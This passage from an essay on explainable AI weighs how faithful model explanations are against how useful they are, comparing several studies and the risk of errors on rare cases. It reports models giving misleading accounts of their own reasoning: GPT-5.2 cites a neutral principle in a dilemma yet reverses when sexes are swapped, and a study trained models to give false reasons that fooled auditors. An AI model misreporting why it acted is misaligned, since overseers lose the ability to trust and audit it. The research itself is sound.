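The gain also varied widely around the average. It was 43% for predictions of diabetes but only 6% for the moral dilemmas, and for some combinations of model and dataset it was zero or negative. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the second answer wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between staying on course, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It stayed on course and explained that, since the numbers were equal, it followed the principle of not taking active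 measures. When the team swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 swerved.

In the questions about income, misleading explanations became more common when the two records differed in education or occupation, but not when they differed in race, sex or age, where one might expect a model's explanations to hide a bias.

To see whether models know something special about themselves, the team replaced each explanation with one written by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell, but not by much:

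| Model family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

Mayne and colleagues emphasise that models' own explanations were better in every family, and the differences are statistically clear. But the other model's explanations achieved about nine-tenths of the gain, even though that model had no access to the computation it was explaining. Two models may answer a question for the same reason, in which case one explanation can be true of both. Still, a predictor's success mostly shows that the explanation gives a sensible reason for the answer. Only the difference of two to four points suggests that a model has information about itself that other models lack.

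The models in this study also had no incentive to mislead. In Pando, Zhong and colleagues trained models to give false reasons, and asking the models for their reasons slightly lowered the auditor's accuracy.

### Whether the two studies disagree

Colin and colleagues conclude that faithfulness is a poor guide to usefulness, while Mayne and colleagues conclude that explanations are partly faithful because they are useful for prediction. These conclusions don't contradict each other, because the two teams define "faithfulness" differently. In Colin and colleagues' study of heatmaps, faithfulness means a good deletion score, and success at predicting the model is called usefulness. Mayne and colleagues, who studied language models, call that success faithfulness. Both teams measured simulatability, and both found that explanations improved it in some tasks and hardly or not at all in others.

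The results would conflict only if the two measures of faithfulness were interchangeable, and Colin's data suggest that they are not. By Mayne's definition, Grad-CAM would be faithful for the huskies and wolves but not for the foxes, although its deletion scores show no such difference. The definition also makes faithfulness depend on the reader. If a botanist could predict the model's output from a heatmap of a leaf and an untrained participant couldn't, the heatmap would be faithful only for the botanist. It seems better to treat successful prediction as evidence of faithfulness, and to look for other evidence that doesn't depend on the reader, such as the result of a deletion.

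Neither study settles whether faithful explanations improve data analysis. The husky task comes closest, because participants had to work out that the model relied on the background, a fault an analyst would want to find.

### Faithfulness as a precondition, an aim or a matter of degree

Jacovi and Goldberg think a false but convincing explanation may be worse than none. In their example, a judge reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's actual reasoning. They would not accept better decisions by users as evidence that an explanation is true of the model, since any explanation that happens to look more convincing when the model is right can help users.

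Rudin goes further and argues that any explanation separate from the model must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model perfectly could replace it. If an explanation disagrees with the model 10% of the time and users can't tell when, Rudin argues, they should trust neither the explanation nor the model. Rudin recommends using models that people can read directly. For example, a model with three rules, based on age and number of past crimes, predicts rearrest about as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information.

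Jacovi and Goldberg also expect every explanation to be wrong somewhere, but they want researchers to measure how faithful an explanation is for a particular model, task or group of inputs, and to decide whether that is enough. This is more helpful to an analyst who has to work with someone else's model. She can tolerate a 10% error rate if she knows that the errors concern newborns and her study is about adults. They also warn that researchers should verify any claim that a model is readable. HingeEBM's printed equation, for example, left out part of the model. Still, Rudin's advice may suit the health researcher, who has the patients' records and needs only a measure of risk. She could fit a readable model to recent patients who had no visit and stop using the vendor's model.

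Guo and colleagues describe faithfulness as one of several proxies that are only weakly tied to the purposes explanations serve. They would instead judge an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. Buchholz defends a similar view on philosophical grounds in *A Means-End Account of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Researchers disagree about what to explain, to whom, how and why, and Buchholz argues that how to explain should depend on the other three, because it is rational to choose different means for different ends.

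This view and the first one agree when an analyst wants to find out what a model does, because only a faithful explanation serves that goal. They differ on other goals, such as making better decisions about individual cases, where Guo and colleagues would accept an explanation that works even if it isn't faithful, and Rudin would not.

Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, propose balancing the two qualities according to the application. They hold that explanations must be faithful in health care, finance and law, but should above all be convincing in education and storytelling. In their medical example, a language model predicts a patient's risk of epilepsy and cites blood counts and hormone levels. This reassures a doctor, but the model actually used the day of the week of the appointment. In their classroom example, a student who asks for the value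 of 5! is better served by 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 than by an account of how the network produced the number, perhaps from memory.

In the second example, the student is asking about factorials rather than the model, so the explanation has to be true of mathematics. The example therefore does not show that plausibility can replace faithfulness. Whether a question is about the model or the world explains both examples better than the stakes do. A hypothesis about epilepsy has high stakes, but researchers can test it on patients even if it came from a poor explanation of a model.

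### Right on average and wrong on rare cases

The most serious objection to judging explanations by a task is that a false explanation can raise the average score and fail on cases that are rare in the test. Suppose analysts have to say whether each patient's predicted risk is far too low. An explanation describes the effect of earlier admissions correctly but states that no diagnosis affects the prediction. It raises the analysts' accuracy from 70% to 76% for most patients. For patients with asthma it lowers it from 70% to 30%, because analysts stop looking for the error. If 4% of the test patients have asthma, overall accuracy is

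0.96 × 76% + 0.04 × 30% = 74.2%,

and the explanation appears to add four points. But nurses may visit asthma patients more often than others. If they make up 25% of the patients in the researcher's study, her accuracy will be 0.75 × 76% + 0.25 × 30% = 64.5%, which is worse than with no explanation.

A defender of the task criterion can reply that this test was badly chosen. The evaluator can include as many asthma patients as the real study has, penalize a missed fault more heavily than a false alarm, and report the result for each group separately.

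The reply is sound only for groups the evaluator thinks of. The team behind the pneumonia models gave up their neural networks because they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that no test on familiar data could reveal. Suppose every doctor in a translation model's training data is a man and every man is a doctor. An analyst finds a neuron that makes the model choose masculine words in Spanish. The neuron might respond to doctors, which would be a bias, or to men, which would not. Both explanations fit all the data, and their predictions differ only for sentences about female doctors or men with other jobs.

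The same objection applies to measures of faithfulness. A deletion score averaged over 1,000 patients hardly changes if the explanation is wrong for the 40 with asthma. Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that their score describes the average case and may not be enough where safety requires a guarantee. An analyst who switches from one criterion to the other gains little if she keeps testing on typical patients. She is less likely to be misled if she checks the explanation separately on the patients her conclusion depends on, and on made-up patients who break the usual patterns.

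### Which tasks need a faithful explanation

How much faithfulness an analyst needs depends on whether a later step would catch the error if the explanation were false.

An analyst looking for faults in a model can easily catch a false alarm. If a bar chart wrongly attributes a prediction to an asthma diagnosis, she can remove the diagnosis, run the model again and see that the prediction doesn't change. A fault that the explanation hides is much more dangerous, because she has no reason to look further. She therefore needs an explanation that is faithful to the model for the patients in her study. Before she relies on an explanation that shows no faults, she should test whether the method reveals a fault planted in a model.

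An audit needs more evidence, because others will act on its conclusions. An auditor who concludes that a vendor's model uses race, or that it doesn't, is making a claim about the model, not just its outputs. Lee and colleagues would require such a claim to be one that an experiment could refute, to hold up when others repeat the analysis on different data, and to predict behaviour nobody has yet observed. They rate four families of methods, including sparse autoencoders and probes, and find that none fully meets all three standards. The same standards apply to a scientist who wants to publish a claim about how a model works. She should also report how the explanation compares with one from a randomised network, how much it varies between runs, and which other explanations would fit.

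If a reader can check an answer directly, as with a path through a maze, the explanation does not need to describe how the model found the answer.

An analyst who wants hypotheses about the world can accept a less faithful explanation if she tests the hypotheses on separate data. Méloux and colleagues exempt this kind of exploratory work from their statistical requirements. Goodfire's result on DNA fragment length and Alzheimer's disease, for instance, came from separate data, so it would stand even if the researchers had misread the original model. Testing false leads from poor explanations still uses up time and data. A successful test supports only the claim about the disease. To claim that the original model had used fragment length, the researchers would have to change the lengths in its input and show that its predictions change.
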